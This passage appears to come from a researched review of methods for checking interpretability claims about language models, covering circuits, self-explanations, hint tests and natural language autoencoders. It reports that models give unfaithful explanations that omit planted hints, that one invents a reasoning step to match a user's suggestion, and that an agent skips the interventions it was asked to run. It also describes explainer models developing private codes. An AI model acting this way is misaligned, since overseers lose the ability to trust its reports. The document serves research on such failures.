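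Mahale's comparison has a weakness too. A third of the circuits had only ten connections and were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two names. Circuits that can't do the task aren't rival explanations of how the model does it. Kappa stayed below 0.05 for circuits that were right about 95% of the time, but at that accuracy it depends on a few mistakes and is little evidence of how the circuits reach their correct answers.

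The two studies can both be correct. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method, fixed its settings for each model, and found circuits that did much the same job. Mahale varied the method, the score and the size, and found circuits that often did different jobs. A supplier can also vary all three unless the checker fixes them in advance.

If the circuits are interchangeable, anyone who only wants to predict or steer a model can use any of them. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. But a component can play a part in a behaviour according to one circuit and no part according to another, and someone looking for a harmful mechanism needs to know which is correct.

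Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select. This is sensible advice for researchers, but it gives a checker more work, because the circuit must be found several times instead of once. The team's own searches took about 736 hours of computing on graphics processors.

### Which of the neurons are necessary?

Some demonstrations involve a group of neurons instead of a whole circuit. In one from Cammarata's essay, removing 18 neurons changes a model's answer to a Lion King riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz chose groups of 12 neurons in three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and tried all 4,096 subsets of each group, but did not test the 18 neurons from Cammarata's example.

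The questions had two steps. For example, to work out who killed the father of the Lion King's main character, a model has to identify Simba and then Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' values with their values on a question about the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step. Replacing random neurons never had this effect.

The whole group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in one model, and seven and eight in the others. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets that shared no neurons could each change the model's preference. A supplier could present either subset as the neurons responsible, and a demonstration that used random neurons as the control would support the claim.

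Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of 15 cases where the right answer had a small lead, and in 4 of 13 where it had a large one. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large leads after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs testing on new questions. The counts cover only subsets of the 12 chosen neurons, and other alternatives may exist elsewhere in the model.

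In a model with 0.6 billion parameters that had to choose between two capital cities, setting a group of 12 neurons to zero cut the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing the same 12 had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions, so the group looked like a convincing explanation. But replacing the neurons' values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the values were nearly the same for every question.

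The group therefore seems to provide something that all these questions need, and Yavuz found no evidence that it carries the name of a particular capital. A supplier could have labelled it "knows the capital of France" and supported that label with a real effect and a proper random control. Swapping in values from another question would expose the mistake and takes very little computation.

### Grading an AI's explanation of a circuit

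An AI agent that writes explanations is also hard to grade if several explanations can pass the same tests. To compare their Claude-based agent with human experts, Haklay and colleagues had a second AI, GPT-5, pick the published description that best fitted each of the agent's descriptions. This method treats the published description as the right answer, so an agent loses marks for finding a different explanation that is also true.

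Some of the published answers were unreliable. The "previous-token" label in Pythia-160M fitted its head less than half the time. In another circuit, which tracks the objects in several boxes, researchers had labelled a large group of heads as fetching the contents of the right box, but the agent found several that didn't do so consistently.

An agent can also get good marks without learning anything from its experiments. Claude had memorised the Mary and John circuit, and GPT-5, which did the marking, showed signs of having memorised it too. For the boxes task, Claude didn't report having memorised the published findings, but it could guess a similar algorithm from the task alone. Researchers have studied only a few simple behaviours in this much detail, so a model trained on the literature has a good chance of guessing their findings.

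Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a test that needs no published answer. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers exchange the weights that determine where each head looks, then separately those that determine what it copies, and average the two changes to get a distance between the heads. They use these distances to score the agent's grouping of heads by function:

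score = (average distance to the nearest other group − average distance within the head's own group) ÷ the larger of the two

A head whose average distance is 0.4 from its own group and 0.5 from the nearest other group scores 0.2. For the Mary and John circuit, the human experts' grouping had an average score of 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. In four of the five circuits tested this way, higher-scoring groupings tended to be closer to the experts'.

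A checker can run this test without trusting the supplier, but the test covers only how the heads are grouped. An agent could sort the heads correctly and describe every group falsely without changing its score. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

### Good hypotheses, poor tests

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested agents on circuits whose components had known functions. They used 84 small networks that other researchers had trained to follow simple programs, such as counting or sorting. The training had tied each step of a program to a particular component, so Khan and colleagues could write down what each of the 163 components did. An agent was also much less likely to have read about these circuits than about the Mary and John circuit.

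The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. It ran on four language models. The best results were 79% for choosing a component's role from five broad types and 83% for identifying what the whole circuit does. Written descriptions of the components were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1.

The agents were better at forming hypotheses than at testing them. For a sample of 17 components, people rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, and the three proprietary models averaged 1.94 out of 2. This rating measures whether the hypotheses were reasonable, not whether they were true. The same models' planned experiments scored between 1.24 and 1.71. One agent suggested that a component detects spam by combining information from earlier words, but planned an experiment that didn't test whether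 the component combines information. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but its code ran without errors only 52% of the time.

Performance on these networks was a poor guide to performance on an ordinary language model. Khan and colleagues tested three of the models on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the best descriptions of the small networks, got one right and seven wrong. It often mistook a signal that correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that a model's success on known circuits is not enough reason to trust its explanation of a new one.

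Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the small networks to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, without telling it what steps to follow. It identified the circuit's overall task about 77% of the time, as often as their own agent did. But it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it only observed the network, and in four it worked from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. The researchers discovered this by inspecting what the agent had done. Someone who saw only the final answers could not have told which ones the agent had tested, so it makes sense to ask for the code too and rerun it.

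## What models say about their own reasoning

A user who wants to know why a model gave an answer can ask it, without needing access to the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, traces the idea of asking a system to explain itself back to programs such as MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a built-in "explanation system". MYCIN reached its conclusions by applying rules that people had written, so it could list the rules it had used. A language model has no such list, and it produces a self-report the same way it produces any other text, one token at a time, after learning from many examples of people explaining themselves.

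### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that answer, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9, the method children learn at school.

The researchers had also traced which features inside the model contributed to the answer. They found two processes running side by side:

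- One process estimates the total. It combines features for numbers near 36 and near 60, and leads to a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other finds the last digit. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The model seems to have memorised the addition table for single digits.

The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95. Nothing in the trace carries a 1.

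The arithmetic in the self-report is correct, since 6 and 9 make 15, and 1, 3 and 5 make 9. Claude could have reached 95 this way, but apparently it didn't. Checking the steps therefore confirms the sum without testing whether the self-report describes how the model computed it.

According to the researchers, Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition through different processes. It developed the circuit by training on text full of numbers and learned how people describe carrying by training on their explanations. Nothing forced the explanation to match the circuit. Claude may also have treated the question as a request for a method the user could follow, in which case the reply was helpful but didn't describe how Claude had computed the answer.

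The trace is also an explanation, so it needs checking. Some good evidence supports it. The last-digit feature was also active in tables of astronomical measurements and in journal citations, at places where the next number depended on adding a 6 and a 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9 in one citation, the year the model predicted changed from 1995 to 1998, which is what the memorised table implies. But the method leaves out part of each computation and doesn't explain why attention heads attend where they do. The researchers also chose examples that gave a clear result, and say that many others did not.

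Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and give a different account. They found that these models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating the helices, using an algorithm they call "Clock". Both accounts could be right, since the models differ. Neither resembles the school method, so it is easier to say that Claude's self-report is wrong than to say exactly what a correct report would be.

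### A record, a prediction or an imitation

People read self-reports in at least three ways, and each way calls for a different test.

Someone who treats a model's self-report as a record of its computation has to compare the report with what the network did. This requires intervening on activations, which raises the difficulties described in the previous sections.

A self-report may also be a prediction about the model's behaviour. "I said yes because the patient is over 60" implies that the answer might change for a similar patient of 40. Anyone who can run the model can test this by changing the age. But a report can pass this test without accurately describing the model's reasoning. For example, Claude's inaccurate claim that it adds by carrying digits still correctly predicts that it will get ordinary sums right.

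A model that explains its own reasoning may be imitating what a person would say in its place. One test is to have a second model explain the same answer. If that explanation is just as informative, the test provides no evidence that the first model's explanation drew on anything inside it.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, considers it unlikely that self-explanations come from genuine introspection. It also objects to the usual tests. Many of them remove the words an explanation mentions and check whether the model's answer changes, but a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. If a model answers "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time, two runs on the same prompt will disagree 48% of the time. A changed answer after a single edit is therefore weak evidence that the edit mattered, so the checker has to run the original and edited prompts many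 times each and compare how often each answer appears.

Some self-reports are easier to test because they name a change to the input that should reverse the model's prediction. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether such changes actually reverse it. This is fairly easy to check by making the change, running the model and looking at the answer. However, replacing the whole input would usually reverse the prediction too and would explain nothing, so the study also measures how close the edited text is to the original. It compares the edits with the evidence that people marked as relevant too, though a good match mainly shows that the explanation is plausible.

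### Hints that models don't mention

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This looks more promising than an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written to reach its answer. But it may also use things that it hasn't written down. Researchers often test for this by planting a hint:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
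2. They ask again, adding a hint that points to a different and wrong option.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They read the reasoning in those cases and count how often it mentions the hint as a reason.

The hint is the only thing that changed, so it probably caused the switch, though some switches happen by chance. Reasoning that supports the wrong option without mentioning the hint leaves out a cause.

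Turpin and colleagues used this design in 2023 and found that chains of thought could consistently omit a cue that had driven the answer. Chen and colleagues extended it in 2025 to models trained to reason at length, which mentioned the cue in only a minority of cases.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) ran a similar test on explanations that models give after answering. Each of 2,116 questions came with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. The models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and Eftekharizadeh turned off extended reasoning in those that offered it.

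| Model | Rise in choosing the hinted option | Explanations that credited the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

Without the hint, the models chose the same wrong options about 22% of the time. The hint therefore decided most of the answers, but the explanations almost never mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh read every apparent mention by hand and searched the other explanations for missed ones. The search found only eight among 8,464 explanations, so careless counting is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the explanations were limited to 48 tokens. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert more often when it resisted the hint (16.7%) than when it followed it (3.1%).

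These models are small by 2026 standards, and the rates may not carry over to larger ones. Omission also occurs without planted hints. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found examples of unfaithful chains of thought while investigating how reasoning models respond to ordinary prompts.

A chain of thought can also contain a step that the model made up to fit the hint. In another of the Anthropic team's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly. The user mentioned getting 4, and Claude's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8. According to the trace, Claude had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning consistently ended at the new one. On an easier problem that needed the square root of 64, Claude worked out 8 whatever the user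 suggested.

The real cosine is about 0.755 if the angle is in radians, so a checker could catch the wrong step with a calculator. To find out that the error came from the user, the checker would have to run the model again with a different suggestion. That test is also easy, but the checker has to suspect the user's remark before thinking to run it.

### What a passed hint test leaves open

A hint test can show that a model left out a cause, but it can't show that an explanation is complete. Suppose a model's answer depends on the hint, the order of the options and a name in the question. If the model mentions only the hint, it passes despite leaving out the other two causes. The tester knows about the hint only from having put it there, and may not know to check for the others.

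Training on hints can make hint tests even less informative. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Hase and Potts, whose training method improved results by 35 percentage points in hint tests but by only 2 points on more general questions. An AI trained this way would look much more candid on hint tests than it was.

Hint tests also depend on the model following the hint. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out that newer models do this less often, leaving few changed answers to examine, which they call the vanishing signal problem. In 2025, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. Some existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness also need testing themselves, and Sun has proposed a framework for judging their reliability.

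### Using explanations to predict answers

Mayne and colleagues suggest measuring what an explanation reveals instead of what it omits. If an explanation gives the real reasons for a decision, reading it should help someone predict the model's other decisions.

In one of their tasks, a model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer. It then predicts what the first model will say about another patient from the same medical dataset, who differs in at most two respects. The predictor does this once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

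normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, it has gained 9 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the explanation's score is 30%. An explanation that makes predictions worse gets a negative score.

The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations improved predictions, correcting between 11% and 36.5% of the wrong ones when averaged over five predictors. This suggests that models' self-reports contain some useful information.

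Part of the shortfall comes from randomness, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently. The researchers ran two models repeatedly to estimate the score of a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer. That score was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations scored 34.9%. The explanations could therefore have included most of the missing information.

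Depending on the model, about 5 to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved, killing the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

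The stated principle sounds reasonable and fits the first case, but one more run refutes it. Explanations did worst on these dilemmas, averaging 6.0%, and best on diagnosing diabetes, at 42.8%. When models predicted people's income, their explanations were most likely to mislead where education or occupation had changed. Changes in sex, race or age made no particular difference, so models don't seem to have been covering up prejudice in general. Mayne and colleagues think that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the relevant facts.

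These scores are averages over cases where a model had no obvious reason to mislead anyone. Mayne and colleagues say such averages may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They leave open how faithfulness in harmless settings relates to faithfulness in a model that is trying to hide something.

### A mistake nobody would have guessed

The things that might matter are easy to list for a table of patients, but not for an ordinary conversation. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that looks for surprising behaviour in responses to real users' prompts and then runs experiments to explain it.

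In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min. Gemma wrote that the function returns values from 2 to 9 when max is 10 and min is 2. The function actually multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so it returns values from 2 to 11. Gemma made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the system renamed the two numbers a and b. The original names suggest the limits of a range, and Gemma appears to have relied on them instead of the arithmetic.

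The explanation came from another model, an investigator that typically ran on Claude Opus 4.6. It ran 5 to 15 experiments on each behaviour, at a cost of about $1–2 per full investigation. Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured effect of each edit, which would be the same whoever suggested it. They don't treat the investigator's written explanations as the truth, because many are probably partly wrong or leave out an important cause.

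This is the best case for checking a self-report. If Gemma's own explanation had identified the names as the cause, a user could have confirmed it by changing them and giving Gemma the program again. The user wouldn't have had to guess which edit to try. But this helps only when the user can change the suspected cause without changing much else. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that suspects it is being tested and doesn't say so. Rewriting the prompt to remove the suspicion could change many other things, so a different answer would be hard to interpret.

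### Does a model know itself better than an outsider does?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the main argument for asking a model about itself, the privileged access hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a suitably prompted model can use internal information that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour.

Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The self-explanations did better for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, even when the other model was stronger. Some of the advantage could arise because a model sees its own private reasoning before explaining itself. But the Gemma 3 models, which don't reason privately, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

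Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Each learned from examples of its own behaviour and, separately, from examples of the other's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

The results may differ because the outsiders had different evidence. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, they were given a single question and answer. A model that gives a lot of weight to age will tend both to decide by age and to write about age, so its explanation can reveal this habit without any introspection. An outsider can't detect the habit from one answer. In the other study, the outsiders had learned from many examples of the target's behaviour, and the advantage disappeared. The tasks and models also differed,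 so this comparison can't establish that the evidence made the difference. Still, giving both sides the same evidence is the stricter test of privileged access.

Other results are mixed. In 2024, Binder and colleagues reported that models could predict some of their own behaviour better than other models could, but Karvonen and colleagues report no such advantage in tests with hints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a 2026 finding about sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Models guessed their own temperature no better than they guessed other models', which suggests that they were reasoning about how models in general behave.

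Concept injection tests for self-knowledge more directly. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added a pattern associated with a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything. The conversation contained no clue to the concept, yet the best model detected and named it about one time in five. A model only imitating human introspection would have no way to name the right concept, so some reports seem to depend on internal states. But the model missed most of the injections, and detecting an injected concept is much simpler than explaining a decision. Eftekharizadeh also describes work by Singh and colleagues in which earlier evidence of introspection did not hold up under stricter controls, including predictions made from the input alone.

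### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't explain themselves well by default, developers could train them to do it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used existing interpretability methods to produce tens of thousands of question-and-answer pairs about a model, then trained models to give the answers. The questions covered what makes a feature active and how the output would change after activation patching or after removing a hint from the prompt.

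For the last two kinds of question, the researchers compared three models on how often they predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour exactly:

| Explainer | After patching | After removing a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same examples | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Training made a large difference to Qwen's predictions. Beforehand, Qwen predicted in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the examples so that about half the answers did change.

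The trained Qwen also beat the trained Llama, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But Qwen could have an advantage even if it could observe nothing about its own computation. It is nearly the same network as the model it is predicting, so it can predict what that model would answer without the hint by working out its own answer to the question, whereas Llama has to predict the answer of a different model.

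The results on features fit that reading. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for agreement with existing labels when trained to describe its own features. Trained to describe those same features, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, a chat version 77.1 and Qwen3-8B 70.3. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained it to convert the smaller model's activations into something like its own. Li and colleagues conclude that the scores depend on how similar the two models' activations are. Someone who doesn't trust a model could therefore use a closely related one instead and get descriptions nearly as good, although the related model may share its faults.

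The training can't make the explanations better than the method that produced the training answers, except by smoothing out some of that method's errors. A model that learns from automated feature labels may also learn to write labels that are too broad. Li and colleagues themselves say that people should always check such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

Karvonen and colleagues found that training models to predict the effects of edits generalized to new kinds of prompt, including hint tests that the models had not trained on. Both trained models predicted about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the same transcripts. Training to write open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. This is bad for a checker, who would find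 the trained model's explanations more convincing and would still have to test each claim.

### Does the explanation use the real cause?

When a model leaves a hint out of its explanation, the transcript can't show why. The part of the computation that produces the explanation may never use the hint, or it may use the hint without naming it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models to find out which. He proposes that researchers compare every encouraging result with a control that is as similar as possible but contains no information about the particular cause, and count only the difference between the two as evidence.

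One test copied activations from the run in which a model chose its answer into the run in which it explained that answer. This shifted the explanation's output by 0.194 on the study's scale, but copying activations from a run where the hint named a different option shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, whatever they contained, so the shift is little evidence that the explanation uses information about the hint.

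In another test, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the activations that encode which option the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions accounted for about 95% of the relevant variation on questions that had not been used to find them. Erasing them moved the explanation's next-word probabilities about 0.28% as far as changing the hint would. This effect was tiny but statistically clear, and it was larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with a similar geometry. However, when Eftekharizadeh repeated the whole procedure with the hint labels scrambled, erasing the resulting directions reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

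None of the three main models passed. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one measure, but the edits along the hint direction were roughly three times as large as the edits in one control and twelve times as large as those in the other, which could explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh also notes a design flaw. Because the answer stayed fixed, changing the hint also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer.

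Eftekharizadeh concludes only that nobody has established that the explanations use the hint, since they might use it in some way that these tests missed. Even this limited result took several kinds of intervention and a set of controls, although the experimenter had planted the cause and could remove it at will. Someone checking an ordinary self-report would first have to find the real cause, which is the work they had hoped to avoid by asking the model.

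## Activations translated into text and back

A self-report comes without any measure of how well it matches the network. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few sentences of English, then rebuilds the activation from those sentences. Each explanation comes with a score, which a program calculates by comparing the rebuilt activation with the original. This check seems similar to multiplying 83 by 97 to see whether they make 8,051, since one might expect that nobody could rebuild the activation from wrong sentences.

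Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They used it to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and published natural language autoencoders (NLAs) for four open models. Other researchers have since tested these NLAs.

### The round trip

Researchers had already trained models, called activation oracles, to answer questions about activations, such as "What language is this text in?" Researchers train an oracle on activations for which they already know the right answer, so its answers to other kinds of question may be unreliable. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a made-up reason about making brand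 names memorable.

An NLA needs no questions and no known answers:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, gets a prompt asking it to describe an activation. The activation itself sits in the prompt, in the place where a word's numbers would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages.
2. The reconstructor, another copy of the model, stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the verbalizer's text and produces a list of numbers.
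3. A program scales the original and the reconstruction to length 1 and measures the distance between them.

Training tries to make the average squared distance, called the loss, as small as possible. Researchers usually report it as the fraction of variance explained:

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average of the activations, and ‖ ‖² means squared distance. Always guessing the average gives a fraction of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the reconstructor has a loss of 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

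The verbalizer learns by trial and error. In the NLAs for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones with a smaller loss more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to reproduce the original activation more closely from the verbalizer's text. The procedure doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving.

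Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This typically gave a fraction of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raised to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-start style helped keep the text readable. An NLA's explanations sound like descriptions of a model's thoughts partly because the verbalizer was first trained to write Claude's guesses about such thoughts.

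### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstructor can work from words that pick out the right activation, even if they don't correctly explain what the activation does. Similarly, a listener told to look for "the man in the green hat who is waiting for his wife" can find him by the hat even if he isn't married.

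An explanation of an activation might have two parts. The first lists words that trigger the activation, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second claims that the model is choosing a gentler way to give bad news. If the words alone are enough to reconstruct the activation, deleting the claim won't affect the reconstruction score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class will affect the score only as far as the new wording changes the reconstruction. Someone could tell the two claims apart by altering the activation and watching the model's replies, because the claims predict different behaviour.

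Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether this happens in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turned competing explanations into activations, and Denamganaï checked which one came closest to the real activation. The NLA's own explanation came closest in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with copies of itself with one claim changed to be false. The second test used only 35 conversations, so its result is compatible with chance.

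In one conversation, the false copy differed by one word, "copyright" instead of "trademark". On average, changes like this increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees. Light rewording that changed no claims increased it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much.

Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original explanation was true, which weakens the test. If the NLA had made up the "trademark" detail, both versions would be false, and even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer either. NLAs make up many details, so the 60.2% may understate how well reconstruction separates true claims from false ones.

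### A true explanation that doesn't help the score

A check should also pass true explanations. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) use a small example to show how a true, informative explanation can fail to improve the score.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). An explanation tells the reconstructor that the activation is horizontal. This is useful information, since it rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor still has to commit to one guess of length 1:

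- If it guesses right, the squared distance is 0 half of the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2.
- If it guesses up, the squared distance is 2 every time.
- Any other direction also averages 2.

Without the explanation, every guess averages 2 as well. The general rule follows from a little algebra. The squared distance between two arrows of length 1 is 2 minus twice their dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers). Averaged over the activations that fit the explanation, this is smallest when the guess points the same way as their mean:

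lowest possible loss = 2 − 2 × (length of the mean)

An explanation can therefore improve the best score only by changing the length of that mean. Adding two more explanations for comparison shows how arbitrary this can be:

| Explanation | Directions left | Length of the mean | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | right, left, up, down | 0 | 2 |
| "Horizontal" | right, left | 0 | 2 |
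| "Right or up" | right, up | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| "Right" | right | 1 | 0 |

"Horizontal" and "right or up" both rule out two of the four directions, but only "right or up" lowers the loss.

Real activations have thousands of numbers and rarely cancel so neatly, so the example can't show how much this matters in practice. Lek and colleagues investigated this with a different training method, Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor gets the explanation and a blurred copy of the activation and has to remove the blur. If the blurred copy could be either "right" or "up", the reconstructor can use the explanation that the activation is horizontal to identify it as "right", so the explanation earns credit.

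Lek and colleagues trained both kinds of NLA on three open models and had another language model compare the claims in the explanations with the source text. For Gemma-3-12B, the text contradicted or didn't support 77.8% of claims with ordinary training and 60.8% with Flow-NLA. The explanations stayed about as useful for answering questions about the text. Lek and colleagues caution that other differences between the runs may have contributed to the drop. Even with Flow-NLA, most claims on all three models lacked support.

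### How much of the text is wrong

Researchers call the made-up parts of an explanation confabulations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured them by running the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and having Claude Haiku 4.5 check each claim against that text. Claims about the general theme were true 64% of the time, claims about particular people or things 28%, and claims about specific details 24%. Most of the false claims were on topic. For instance, the NLA named a chronicle that didn't appear in a passage about Korean historical records.

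The released NLAs for open models did worse. For each of the four, Lek and colleagues found that the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims. One source text gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. A Qwen NLA's explanation gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. These names are wrong, but two of them share some letters with "Grizzell", which may help a reconstructor.

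These explanations still contain a lot of information. A model that saw only an explanation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained new NLAs by the original method, the explanations became more useful as reconstruction improved, but also less accurate and less well written. An index combining unsupported claims with writing faults rose with the fraction of variance explained in all three models, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Neither result gives a checker much reason to treat better reconstruction as a sign of more accurate claims.

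In another experiment, researchers changed the warm start by training an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on deliberately false summaries written by Claude, then continued with the usual training. This NLA explained 68% of the variance, against 70% for a control that started from ordinary summaries. A judge model rated 99.3% of its claims as wrong about the text. For the control, the share of wrong claims rose from 79% at the start of training to about 92%.

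The false summaries still quoted the last word of each snippet correctly. That part of an explanation seems to matter most for reconstruction, since an NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 0.67. The same researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary. Training removed it completely within 100 rounds, presumably because the explanations have a length limit and a sentence that never changes can't help the reconstructor. False statements that vary with the text can help, so training is less likely to remove them.

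*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tests whether changing one specific claim at a time makes the reconstruction worse. On the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims tested. It survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests it depends on the general topic rather than the particular facts.

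The 2% is a lower bound, because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control where the activation was known to contain a topic, the method detected it only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would still be only about 7%.

All of these error rates are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading the text. But someone who already has the text needs an NLA for claims about what the model is planning or believes, and they can't look those up. The error rates for such claims might be higher or lower.

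### Private codes

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together can also develop a code. Suppose the verbalizer writes "the lamp is red" whenever a story is about a sailor. If the reconstructor learns to associate red lamps with sailors, the sentence improves the score even when the story has no lamp.

Dingeto looked for codes like this in small artificial models. Their inputs came from fixed templates for a story or a marketplace, so the true content of every activation was known. Standard training produced codes in all five runs. In one case, the code used a detail that the model had not yet read when it computed the activation, so the claim about that detail could not have described the activation.

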